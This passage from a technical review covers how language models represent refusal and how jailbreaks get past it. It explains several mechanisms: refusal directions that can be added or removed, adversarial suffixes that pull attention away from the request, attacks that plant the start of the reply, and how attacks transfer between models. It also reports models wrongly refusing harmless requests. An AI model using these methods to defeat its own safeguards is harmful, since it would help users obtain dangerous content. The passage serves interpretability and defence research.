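Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used differences in means to compute a separate refusal direction for each of eleven kinds of request, including harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests.

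The researchers added each direction in turn while the models handled 200 requests, half of which deserved a refusal. They chose the requests so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of those that deserved a refusal and exactly half of those that didn't. In a separate test, they removed each direction and counted how many of the model's original refusals disappeared. They also tried a mixed direction, computed from all eleven kinds pooled together.

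| Result | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of requests that deserve it, one direction added | 92–100% | 65–100% | 50–97% |
| Refusal of harmless requests, one direction added | 93–100% | 70–100% | 47–100% |
| Refusals undone, one direction removed | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Refusals undone, mixed direction removed | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything, including the harmless requests. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The table is a somewhat unfair test of whether the directions differ, since any two look alike once a model refuses everything, but they report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates at 50 and 47 percent, about where they had started.

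The directions differed much more in the wording they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. The one for incomplete requests made it say briefly that it was confused, and the safety directions made it talk about harm or the law. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for a safety direction and a direction for questions the model refuses because it doesn't know the answer. Adding either one generally raised refusal, most strongly in Llama, but the model gave different reasons for refusing.

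Simple geometry can account for the results of both adding and removing directions, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose each of the eleven directions combines a shared part with an equally large part specific to one kind of refusal, and the specific parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. Adding any of them pushes the model toward refusal because the shared part is 71 percent as long as the whole vector.

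Removing a direction to prevent refusal requires a closer match to the shared direction than adding one to cause refusal. If a unit vector $u$ has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the shared direction, removing $u$ leaves a share $1-c^2$ of the signal along the shared direction. With $c = 0.71$, half the signal remains, which may be enough for a refusal. Averaging the eleven directions mostly cancels the parts specific to each and raises $c$ to 0.96, so only about 8 percent remains. This would explain why almost any of the directions can cause refusal while only removing their average reliably prevents it. The real directions are less uniform than this calculation assumes, since removing single directions from Qwen undid between 1 and 74 percent of refusals.

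The same reasoning may explain why Arditi and colleagues found one direction to be enough in 2024. They drew their harmful requests from four datasets, so they were averaging over many kinds of harm, and they tested only harmful requests. Joad and colleagues report that removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of 30 to 50 percent for several other kinds of request. That is hard to reconcile with their pooled test, in which removing the general safety direction undid only 2 to 14 percent of refusals. The effect of removing a direction evidently depends a good deal on the test set and on how the direction was computed.

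### From recognising harm to refusing

If many directions lead to one decision, some features should represent the reasons for refusing and others the refusal itself, with the reasons coming earlier. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this order in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the sparse autoencoder features that most affected refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, which they called refusal features. They interpreted the features found in only some categories as representing particular harms.

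Reversing and amplifying the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Doing the same to a hundred times as many random features weakened the refusal features by only 5 and 19 percent. The probability that the answer began with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, also fell much further when the researchers changed the harm features than when they changed random ones. These results support the idea that the harm features influence the refusal features. It is less certain that the refusal features are labeled correctly, because a feature for harm in general would also appear in all seven categories, and Yeo and colleagues would have counted it as a refusal feature. Seven or ten features may also span fewer than seven or ten dimensions, since feature directions can overlap.

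Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked whether separate paths to refusal ever converge. In Gemma 2 9B, they compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. At layer 20 of 42, the directions for the two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart. Suppressing 250 autoencoder features associated with harm lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left the rate for questions about the model at 100 percent. Suppressing 250 features associated with self-reference lowered the refusal rate for questions about the model to 35 percent, while the model still refused 95 percent of harmful requests.

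By layer 31, the separation had partly broken down. Suppressing the harm features there raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 5, but it also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65, compared with only 0.05 at layer 20.

Khindkar and Povarova interpret their results as evidence for two separate circuits, partly because the two sets of features act at different depths. But the overlap at layer 31 fits at least as well with two early detectors that feed a shared late stage. Khindkar and Povarova themselves suggest that layer 31 handles the language of refusal rather than the type of request. The experiment used only 10 to 20 test requests per category, and the 95 percent interval for the 0.65 runs from 0.05 to 1.35, so the results can't establish which interpretation is right.

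### How narrow the decision point is

A shared late stage should show up as a point in the network where activations use fewer dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the number of dimensions in use at the last token before the reply with the participation ratio, which equals $k$ when activations vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the rest. The ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS 20B. At positions inside the request, it was above 33 in the three models with reported figures.

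In OLMo-3, the ten most important attention heads accounted for 45 percent of the attention heads' contribution to the refusal decision, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. The MLPs also contributed a large share. Many parts of the network therefore contribute to the decision, even though the activations at the decision token use only about 15 dimensions.

We would expect this from a bottleneck, but it isn't specific to refusal. The last token before a reply is part of a fixed template, the same for every request, so its activations should vary less than those of ordinary words, whatever the model is about to do. Other decisions also pass through this point. In OLMo-3, the direction for refusing had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the direction for judging whether an action is right or wrong. A space of 8 to 15 dimensions has room for several decisions, and the measurement doesn't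 show that refusal takes up just one dimension.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that the inputs to refusal differ between models. The study swapped part of the activation between two matched requests and measured how much of the change in refusal carried over. In OLMo-3, swapping 16 directions of moral content instead of one raised the carry-over for moral judgement from 0.05 to 0.66. For refusal, it levelled off at about 0.24, close to the level for a single harm direction. In Llama 3.1, the figure for refusal was 0.85, about as high as for moral judgement, which suggests that Llama's refusals draw on much more than a simple representation of harm. The OLMo-3 result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the difference between refusal and judgement could be due to chance.

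### Where to measure the direction

Where researchers estimate a direction can also affect how many they seem to need. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared directions estimated from the residual stream with directions estimated from a layer's new output just before it joins the stream. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention and instead carries information through the text in a continually updated internal state. They used the directions to strengthen refusal against an attack that normally succeeded on 98 percent of harmful requests.

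A direction estimated from the new output reduced the compliance rate to 6 percent, whether the researchers added it to that output or to the residual stream. A direction estimated from the stream left the rate at 100 percent, apparently because adding it made the text repetitive, and the automated judge counted repetitive text as compliance. In Mistral 7B, a transformer, the corresponding rates were 15, 23 and 48 percent.

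Refusal is therefore represented in the residual stream, since a push there works if the direction is a good one. The direction is harder to estimate there, probably because the stream also contains everything that earlier layers have added. The thirteen models of 2024 show that it can be done, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that their directions from the stream could work over a narrow range of strengths. They describe their own direction as one dominant axis in a larger subspace. Against attacks that asked the model to play a role, it reduced the success rate only from 81.5 to 30 percent, and they needed a second direction to do better.

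### How many dimensions it takes to control refusal

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. Control should improve up to that number and then level off, whether directions are added or removed. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One dimension was enough to control safety refusals, although different ways of computing it gave different directions that worked. We would expect this if several inputs feed one decision, because pushing on any one of them would be enough.

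The same subspaces did little to stop a model from refusing when its instructions told it to refuse every request. Wang and colleagues computed new subspaces for this kind of refusal, but removing even five dimensions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. They infer that instructed refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. But they estimated the safety directions from requests, before the model had answered, and the new ones from the ends of finished answers. The new directions may therefore represent text that contains a refusal rather than the decision to refuse.

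Counting dimensions from the spread of activations can also mislead. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), it takes substantially more components to account for 80 percent of the variation in mistaken refusals of harmless requests than in refusals of harmful ones. Some of that variation may reflect differences among the requests and have no effect on refusal. Other methods also give different subspaces. Winninger's *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) finds multi-dimensional subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 within seconds, but leaves open how they relate to those that other methods find.

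### Why one sufficient direction is not the whole mechanism

Adding a vector that makes a model refuse explains little about how the model normally refuses, because the vector may enter the process at any stage and may be far stronger than anything the model produces on its own. Removing a direction is more informative, because it shows that the model was using something along it. Even then, the direction may be only one step in a longer process, or one of several inputs that together keep a score above its threshold.

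The chain from a harm direction to a refusal can extend over more than one pass through the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which adding a harm direction at layer 10 made a refusal word more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and had disappeared by the output. Applying the same direction throughout the answer did make the model refuse. The model produces text one token at a time and reads back what it has written, so an effect too weak to determine one token can still build up over many.

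The loop has more influence in reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered such models toward compliance on 100 harmful requests they had refused. Steering worked less well when the model had to keep its original reasoning than when it could write new reasoning while being steered. Reasoning written under steering also affected the answer when reused without steering. Reblitz-Richardson found that written reasoning influenced GPT-OSS 20B without any activation steering. The model refused in all seven cases tested when its reasoning began with an analysis that treated a harmless request as harmful.

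## What a universal suffix does inside a chat model

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings that make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse. A single string could work when added to the end of many different requests. Some strings also worked on several models, including proprietary ones, according to the history of jailbreaks (attacks that get a model past its safeguards) in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026).

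The strings are mostly gibberish to a person. How well a shared string works depends heavily on the model. Arditi and colleagues list success rates on HarmBench's harmful requests, using each model's default system prompt.

| Model | No attack | One suffix for many requests | A separate suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
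| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

In the Qwen models, a shared suffix worked almost as well as a tailored one. The largest and smallest Llama 2 models were equally vulnerable to tailored suffixes, but the largest was much less vulnerable to shared ones.

Newer models often resist these strings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a universal suffix made for Qwen 2.5 produced almost no harmful content in the 14B and 32B versions, though one made for Llama 3.1 8B was partly effective. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used similar strings to make AI agents carry out an attacker's instructions. Strings made on a small Qwen model succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5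 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other kinds of universal jailbreak still work on some leading models. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of known techniques, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025)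 also describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them.

These tests cover whole products, which can include filters and monitors as well as the model's own refusals, so they reveal little about what happens inside a model. Researchers have studied small open models to learn that.

### Attention moves from the request to the suffix

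Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests that it refused, presenting each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with random strings, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the suffix.

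The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction contributed far less when the suffix was present. These heads normally attend mostly to the harmful request, but with the suffix added, much of their attention went to the suffix instead.

This suggests that the suffix works by drawing the heads' attention away from the request. But Arditi and colleagues did not test whether restoring that attention brought refusal back. They also acknowledge that one model and one suffix can't establish a general mechanism. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) plots the same suppression for several models, but finds that changes perpendicular to the refusal direction also help predict whether a suffix succeeds.

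### Twelve hundred suffixes on one model

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied why some suffixes are much more universal than others in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each found using a single harmful request, and tested every one on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent (roughly 150 to 440). Even the strongest would not count as universal by FAR.AI's standard. But a suffix that was found using one request and works on hundreds of others must exploit something those requests have in common.

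Yeo and colleagues found the 2023 method ineffective on the same model. The spread may also explain this conflicting result, since a researcher who tested a few typical suffixes and none of the strongest might reach the same conclusion.

The order of the text limits what a suffix can do. The request comes first, then the suffix, then a few fixed template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and finally the reply. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the suffix can't change the model's activations at the request's tokens. It can influence the reply directly, when the reply's tokens attend to it, or through the template tokens, which can take in information from the suffix and pass it on.

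Ben-Tov and colleagues separated these routes with attention knockout. For each token, an attention head computes weights that determine how much information the token takes from each earlier one. Knockout sets chosen weights to zero and rescales the rest so that they still add up to 1. The researchers blocked only the path from the suffix to the template tokens, so the reply could still attend directly to the suffix. The attacks depended on the blocked path, so the direct route was not enough.

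The researchers also tested whether the path is sufficient by using patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied the template tokens' activations from a successful attack into a run where the model would otherwise refuse. This was usually enough to make the model comply, so most of a suffix's effect passes through these few tokens.

### Measuring how much of the update comes from the suffix

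An attention weight alone is a poor measure of influence, because a head can attend strongly to a token and copy very little from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each part of the prompt adds to the activation. In one layer, the attention heads add the following vector to the last token before the reply, at position $i$:

$$y_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W^{(h)} x_j .$$

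Here $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, $x_j$ is that token's activation, and the matrix $W^{(h)}$ determines what the head copies from it. Let $y_i^{S}$ be the part of the sum that comes from the suffix's tokens. In its simplest form, the suffix's dominance is its share of the total,

$$D_S = \frac{y_i^{S} \cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^2} .$$

If the suffix contributes (3, 0) and everything else contributes (1, 2), the total is (4, 2). The suffix's dominance is then 12/20, or 0.6, and the dominance of the rest is 0.4. A contribution perpendicular to the total has a dominance of zero, however large it is.

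The suffixes dominated the template tokens more than 1.5 times as strongly as other text in the same place. Suffixes that dominated these tokens more strongly also tended to work on more requests. We would expect this if universality comes from a bottleneck. Every request has to influence the decision to refuse through the same few template tokens, so a string that dominates those tokens can work whatever the request is about.

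A correlation across suffixes doesn't prove this, because a better-optimised suffix might dominate more and work better for some unrelated reason. Together with the knockout and patching results, though, it is strong evidence that the path matters. An earlier study, *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024), found a similar pattern without tracing the path. It reports that the final activation for a request with a suffix correlates strongly with the activation for the suffix alone, much as Zhang and colleagues found for universal image patterns.

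### Crowding out the request or pushing against refusal

Dominance doesn't establish how the suffix prevents refusal. The suffix might displace information from the request, so that less evidence of harm reaches the template tokens. Or it might add a vector that points away from refusal, making it the text equivalent of a steering vector. Either mechanism would produce a high dominance score and would be stopped by knockout.

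Suppose an attention head gives 80 percent of its attention to a request whose tokens carry a refusal signal of 5, and the rest to tokens that carry none. It passes on a signal of 4. If a suffix with no refusal signal then takes 60 percent of the attention, every other weight shrinks to 40 percent of its original value, and the signal falls to 1.6. For a more blatant request with a signal of 10, the signal passed on falls from 8 to 3.2.

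Suppose instead that the suffix adds −2.4 to the signal. The first request again falls to 1.6, but the second only falls from 8 to 5.6. If the model refuses whenever the signal is above 3.5, it still refuses the second request, whereas crowding out gets both answered. Crowding out removes a fixed fraction of the signal, so it removes more of the signal from requests that the model would refuse strongly, which makes it a natural explanation for universality.

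The shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues observed fits this account, as does an odd failure reported in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. With the universal suffix, the two Qwen 2.5 models complied but wrote about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. The suffix may crowd out the subject of a request along with its harm. When an attack works, the model probably recovers the subject because the tokens of the reply can attend to the request directly.

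Other evidence suggests that attack text also counteracts refusal. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied several kinds of successful jailbreak, including optimised suffixes, in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They kept only pairs of prompts in which the model refused a harmful request when it was asked plainly but answered it under attack. About 10,000 attempts yielded 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

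Researchers measured how much each attention head's output contributed to the refusal direction. About 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first four layers, contributed much less under attack. The researchers also traced each head's output to individual tokens. Compared with harmless text, the attack's words typically lowered these heads' contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations. If the attack worked only by crowding out other text, neutral words would be enough, so some of the effect seems to come from what the heads copy from the attack.

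A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by leaving a head's attention on the suffix but replacing what the head copies from it with the average for ordinary text. The attack should still succeed if the suffix works only by crowding out the request, but fail if it depends on an added vector.

Yin and colleagues did intervene on the heads, though in a different way. Without any attack text, they pushed the outputs of eight of the suppressed heads away from refusal. Llama 3 then answered 95 percent of harmful requests and Llama 2 answered 82 percent, up from almost none. Doing the same to about 20 random heads raised the rates only to 4 and 10 percent. Weakening a few early heads is enough to prevent most refusals, but the researchers note that real attacks may also act in other ways.

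The bottleneck and the refusal direction are compatible explanations. A suffix lowers the activation along the refusal direction at the last token, and the bottleneck explains how one string can do this for so many requests. The suffix can lower that activation by keeping the request's contribution small, so it doesn't need to add a fixed "don't refuse" vector.

### Does the model still register the harm?

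Yin and colleagues argue that jailbreaks bypass a model's recognition of harm without erasing it. In each model, they found 17 to 19 attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, that contributed more to the refusal direction under attack than for the plain request. Dozens of others hardly changed. A suffix cannot erase anything at the request's own tokens, because those tokens come before it.

The evidence is less clear at the last token before the reply, where attacks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of it intact. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the signal's average strength was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for attacks, a drop of 44 percent. In Llama 3 the drop was about 28 percent. The heads that responded more strongly under attack were responding mainly to the attack's words, so they may be detecting suspicious phrasing rather than the harm in the original request.

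*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) puts more weight on the loss and reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm. The studies probably disagree partly because they measure in different places. Arditi and colleagues measured the whole activation at the last token, where the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless prompts. Yin and colleagues measured individual attention heads, some of which can keep the signal even when the others outweigh it.

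### Weakening the path

If suffixes work by dominating the last tokens before the reply, a defender can weaken the contributions that dominate most. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this and at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss in the model's ordinary abilities. The small loss makes sense because ordinary text rarely dominates these tokens as strongly as the suffixes do.

The defence is also evidence about the mechanism, since it changes the suffix's influence directly instead of comparing suffixes. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) provides similar evidence. An attention sink is a token, often a punctuation mark or part of the chat template, that receives far more attention from later tokens than most others. The paper finds that suffix tokens tend to become sinks. Weakening their influence cut attack success by up to 84 percent, and strengthening it made attacks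 more successful. The paper traces this effect to the refusal direction.

Neither result shows that the weakness is gone. Some attacks still succeeded, and a defence that works against existing attacks may fail against new ones made with the defence in place, as Jetley and colleagues found when they shrank photographs.

### Other ways to take over the same tokens

It is uncertain how far the bottleneck explains jailbreaks in general, because Ben-Tov and colleagues studied one family of attacks on small models. Yeo and colleagues tested suffixes in ordinary language that make a harmful request look more innocent. These weakened the refusal features by 72 percent in Gemma 2 2B and by 35 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. In one Gemma example, a single word caused most of the drop. Also suppressing the harm features made little further difference, which suggests that the word had already cut off much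 of their influence on refusal. The gibberish strings have a similar effect, but Yeo and colleagues did not test whether both kinds of suffix work through the same attention path.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* gives more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. A vector computed from the activations for one type of jailbreak also reduced the success of other types with very different wording.

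An ordinary instruction can have a similar effect without any search. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares four-option multiple-choice questions from a standard test of hazardous knowledge with open-ended versions of the same questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused, but below 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the level for harmless questions.

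The cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter. It reduced the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals usually do, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Some of this drop is trivial, since a model that follows the instruction can't begin with "I". That doesn't explain as easily why the similarity with the refusal direction also fell. Epifantsev and colleagues think that choosing a letter competes with refusing, and they tested this by switching off the ten heads that contributed most to the choice. The probability of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. The competition therefore seems real, but these heads account for only a small part of it. In Qwen3 8B, switching off the corresponding heads did not restore refusal.

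Attention explains even less of an attack that writes the beginning of the model's reply. The hostile text then comes after the template tokens, so it can't act through them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that blocking early attention from the rest of the reply to the planted opening raised refusal from 3 to 24 percent, compared with 1 percent for a matched control, but the attack still succeeded most of the time. Adding a harm direction throughout the reply also restored some refusals. At the more effective of two layers, it restored 34 percentage points more than a random vector of the same length did.

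## When a perturbation made on one model works on another

The transfer rates reported in 2017 for six ImageNet networks did not show whether the networks' shared weakness came from their data or their design. Other researchers have since varied the models, the data and the type of input. Their results help show what two models must share for a perturbation made on one to work on the other, and whether they must represent inputs along the same internal directions.

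### Counting the directions that two networks share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to count attack directions. They started from the gradient $g$ of the loss at one image, which is the direction in which a small step raises the loss fastest. A perturbation doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. If the loss rises almost linearly, a unit vector $r$ works as long as enough of it lies along the gradient, that is, if $g\cdot r \ge \alpha\|g\|$ for some threshold $\alpha$. In $d$ dimensions, the largest number of mutually perpendicular vectors that can meet this condition is

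$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\, d\big).$$

The bound holds because the squares of the gradient's components along perpendicular unit vectors add up to at most $\|g\|^2$, so if each of $k$ components is at least $\alpha\|g\|$, then $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. A suitable rotation of the unit vectors reaches this limit. In four dimensions, for example, the vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along each of the four axes, so $\alpha = 0.5$ allows four directions.

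The researchers built such sets of perpendicular perturbations for pairs of networks that classify handwritten digits. Each perturbation had a length of 5, equivalent to changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted how many fooled the first network and how many of those also fooled the second. They also tested random mixtures of the perturbations and a single step along the gradient.

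| Networks | Directions that fooled the first, per image | Of these, also fooled the second | Mixtures that fooled the first | Mixtures that fooled the second | Transfer of the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% | 68% |

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the fully connected networks share a space of about 25 adversarial dimensions, but this count mostly reflects how far the attacker may move an image compared with the image's distance from the decision boundary. A linear classifier, whose output depends on only one direction, can produce the same count. If an image is at distance 1 from the boundary and the attacker may move it by 5, then $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the lemma gives 25 perpendicular perturbations that reach the boundary.

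One shared gradient direction per image could account for most of the table, including the results for mixtures. When $k$ perpendicular vectors each have a component of $1/\sqrt{k}$ along the gradient, mixing them equally gives a vector exactly along the gradient. A random mixture with positive weights still has roughly 80 percent of its length in that direction. (The weights were presumably positive, because a mixture with random signs would point away from the boundary half the time.) That would explain why the mixtures transferred almost as well as the gradient step, even between the convolutional networks, where only 2 of 15 individual directions did.

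The same researchers measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. Along an adversarial direction, digits were on average 1.64 from one network's boundary, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, but a perturbation of length 5 still crossed both boundaries. For most pairs of models, including pairs of a neural network and a linear classifier, the boundaries were also close along random directions and along lines between digits of different classes. Models whose boundaries are this close in every direction have learned nearly the same function, so perturbations can transfer between them without a special set of adversarial directions.

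### Perturbations made from the data alone

If models share weaknesses because they learned from the same data, an attacker should be able to make a perturbation from the data without using any model. Tramèr and colleagues did this for handwritten 3s and 7s. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 as a direction and moved every digit a distance of 4 along it, toward the other class. People could still read the digits easily, though some contained a faint trace of the other digit.

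| Model | Accuracy, original digits | Accuracy, shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

One direction, computed without using a model, lowered the accuracy of all four models. Malware detectors had the same weakness. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of a program's 1,000 yes-or-no features cut a linear model's accuracy to 65 percent and a neural network's to 72 percent.

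For linear classifiers, this kind of transfer is a theorem. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, considered all the linear classifiers that separate the same two groups of points. One of them leaves the widest gap, and its unit normal $w^*$ is a weighted sum of training points,

$$w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0,$$

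where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 according to the label of point $x_i$. Take any other classifier that separates the points, with score $w\cdot x + b$. Its alignment with $w^*$ is

$$w\cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w\cdot x_i + b) > 0,$$

because the terms with $b$ cancel and a correct classifier makes every $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)$ positive. Every accurate linear classifier therefore has some component along $w^*$, and moving a point far enough against its label along $w^*$ changes the prediction.

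The weak part of the theorem is "far enough", since the distance required for a given point can be large. Charles and colleagues extend the result to classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source, and to a restricted class of two-layer networks. They also prove that the direction constructed for these networks transfers to linear classifiers, but the one constructed for linear classifiers need not transfer to the networks. They suggest that perturbations transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries. This fits the 2017 results, in which the VGG-19 pattern fooled the shallower VGG-F more often than the VGG-F pattern fooled VGG-19.

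Attacks don't always transfer between models trained on the same data. Tramèr and colleagues gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7, so the product of the two pixels determined the label. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel alone predicts the label, but a quadratic model can multiply the two. Attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60 percent of the time on the original digits. On the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other. The linear model failed under ordinary gradient attacks, and the quadratic model failed when the attacker reversed the relation between the two pixels. The researchers had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

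The example is artificial, but it shows that two accurate models can learn from identical data and both be vulnerable without sharing any weakness. For a perturbation made on one to work on the other, the models must also use the same features of the data.

### Do similar chat models have the same weaknesses?

Chat models are a harder test of transfer because they differ in size, training text and safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 10,329 prompts (313 harmful requests, each disguised in 33 ways). Every model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful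 and helpful they were.

To compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activation at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in models A and B, the similarity of the models is

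$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|} .$$

Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B had a similarity of 0.28, meaning that, on average, 44 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours were the same in both. We would expect two unrelated lists to share about one. Similarities above 0.5, or 67 shared neighbours, were rare.

Their measure of transfer is the chance that a jailbreak that worked on one model had a higher average score on a second model than a jailbreak that failed on the first. A value of 50 percent would mean that success on the first model gives no information about how a jailbreak scores on the second. No pair of very similar models had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had high transfer. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation between similarity and transfer loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

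The relation looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there are only six of those, which form 15 pairs. Three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models from one family often share training data, and developers sometimes train the smaller ones on the outputs of the larger. The upward trend could therefore come partly from differences between pairs within a family and pairs from different families.

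An audience member at the talk also pointed out that a model just before refusal training and the same model just after it should represent harmless prompts almost identically, yet only the later one refuses harmful requests. Similarity on harmless text therefore can't by itself determine which jailbreaks work on both models.

### Convergence without shared directions

The similarity measure comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Angell and colleagues describe it, the hypothesis holds that models trained with different data, goals and even media are converging on a shared statistical representation of the world. If so, transfer should become easier as models improve, and a weakness in one advanced model would exist in most others.

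The evidence for convergence is much weaker than that. The overlap of 44 neighbours in 100 is far above chance, but two competent models will place questions about cooking near each other even if they differ in every other way. Barez and colleagues also found the support for a common internal representation fragile.

The measure also cannot detect whether two models use the same directions. Rotating all of a model's activations changes their directions but not the distances between them, so each prompt keeps the same neighbours. Two models could score a perfect 1 even if their refusal directions were at right angles in raw coordinates. A high score is therefore compatible with the proof by Gupta and colleagues that an attack on activations usually fails on a rotated copy of the same network. Angell and colleagues retitled their study *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*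 when they published it at ICLR in 2026, but the representations it describes share neighbourhoods, which is a weaker property than sharing directions.

### Making two models more alike

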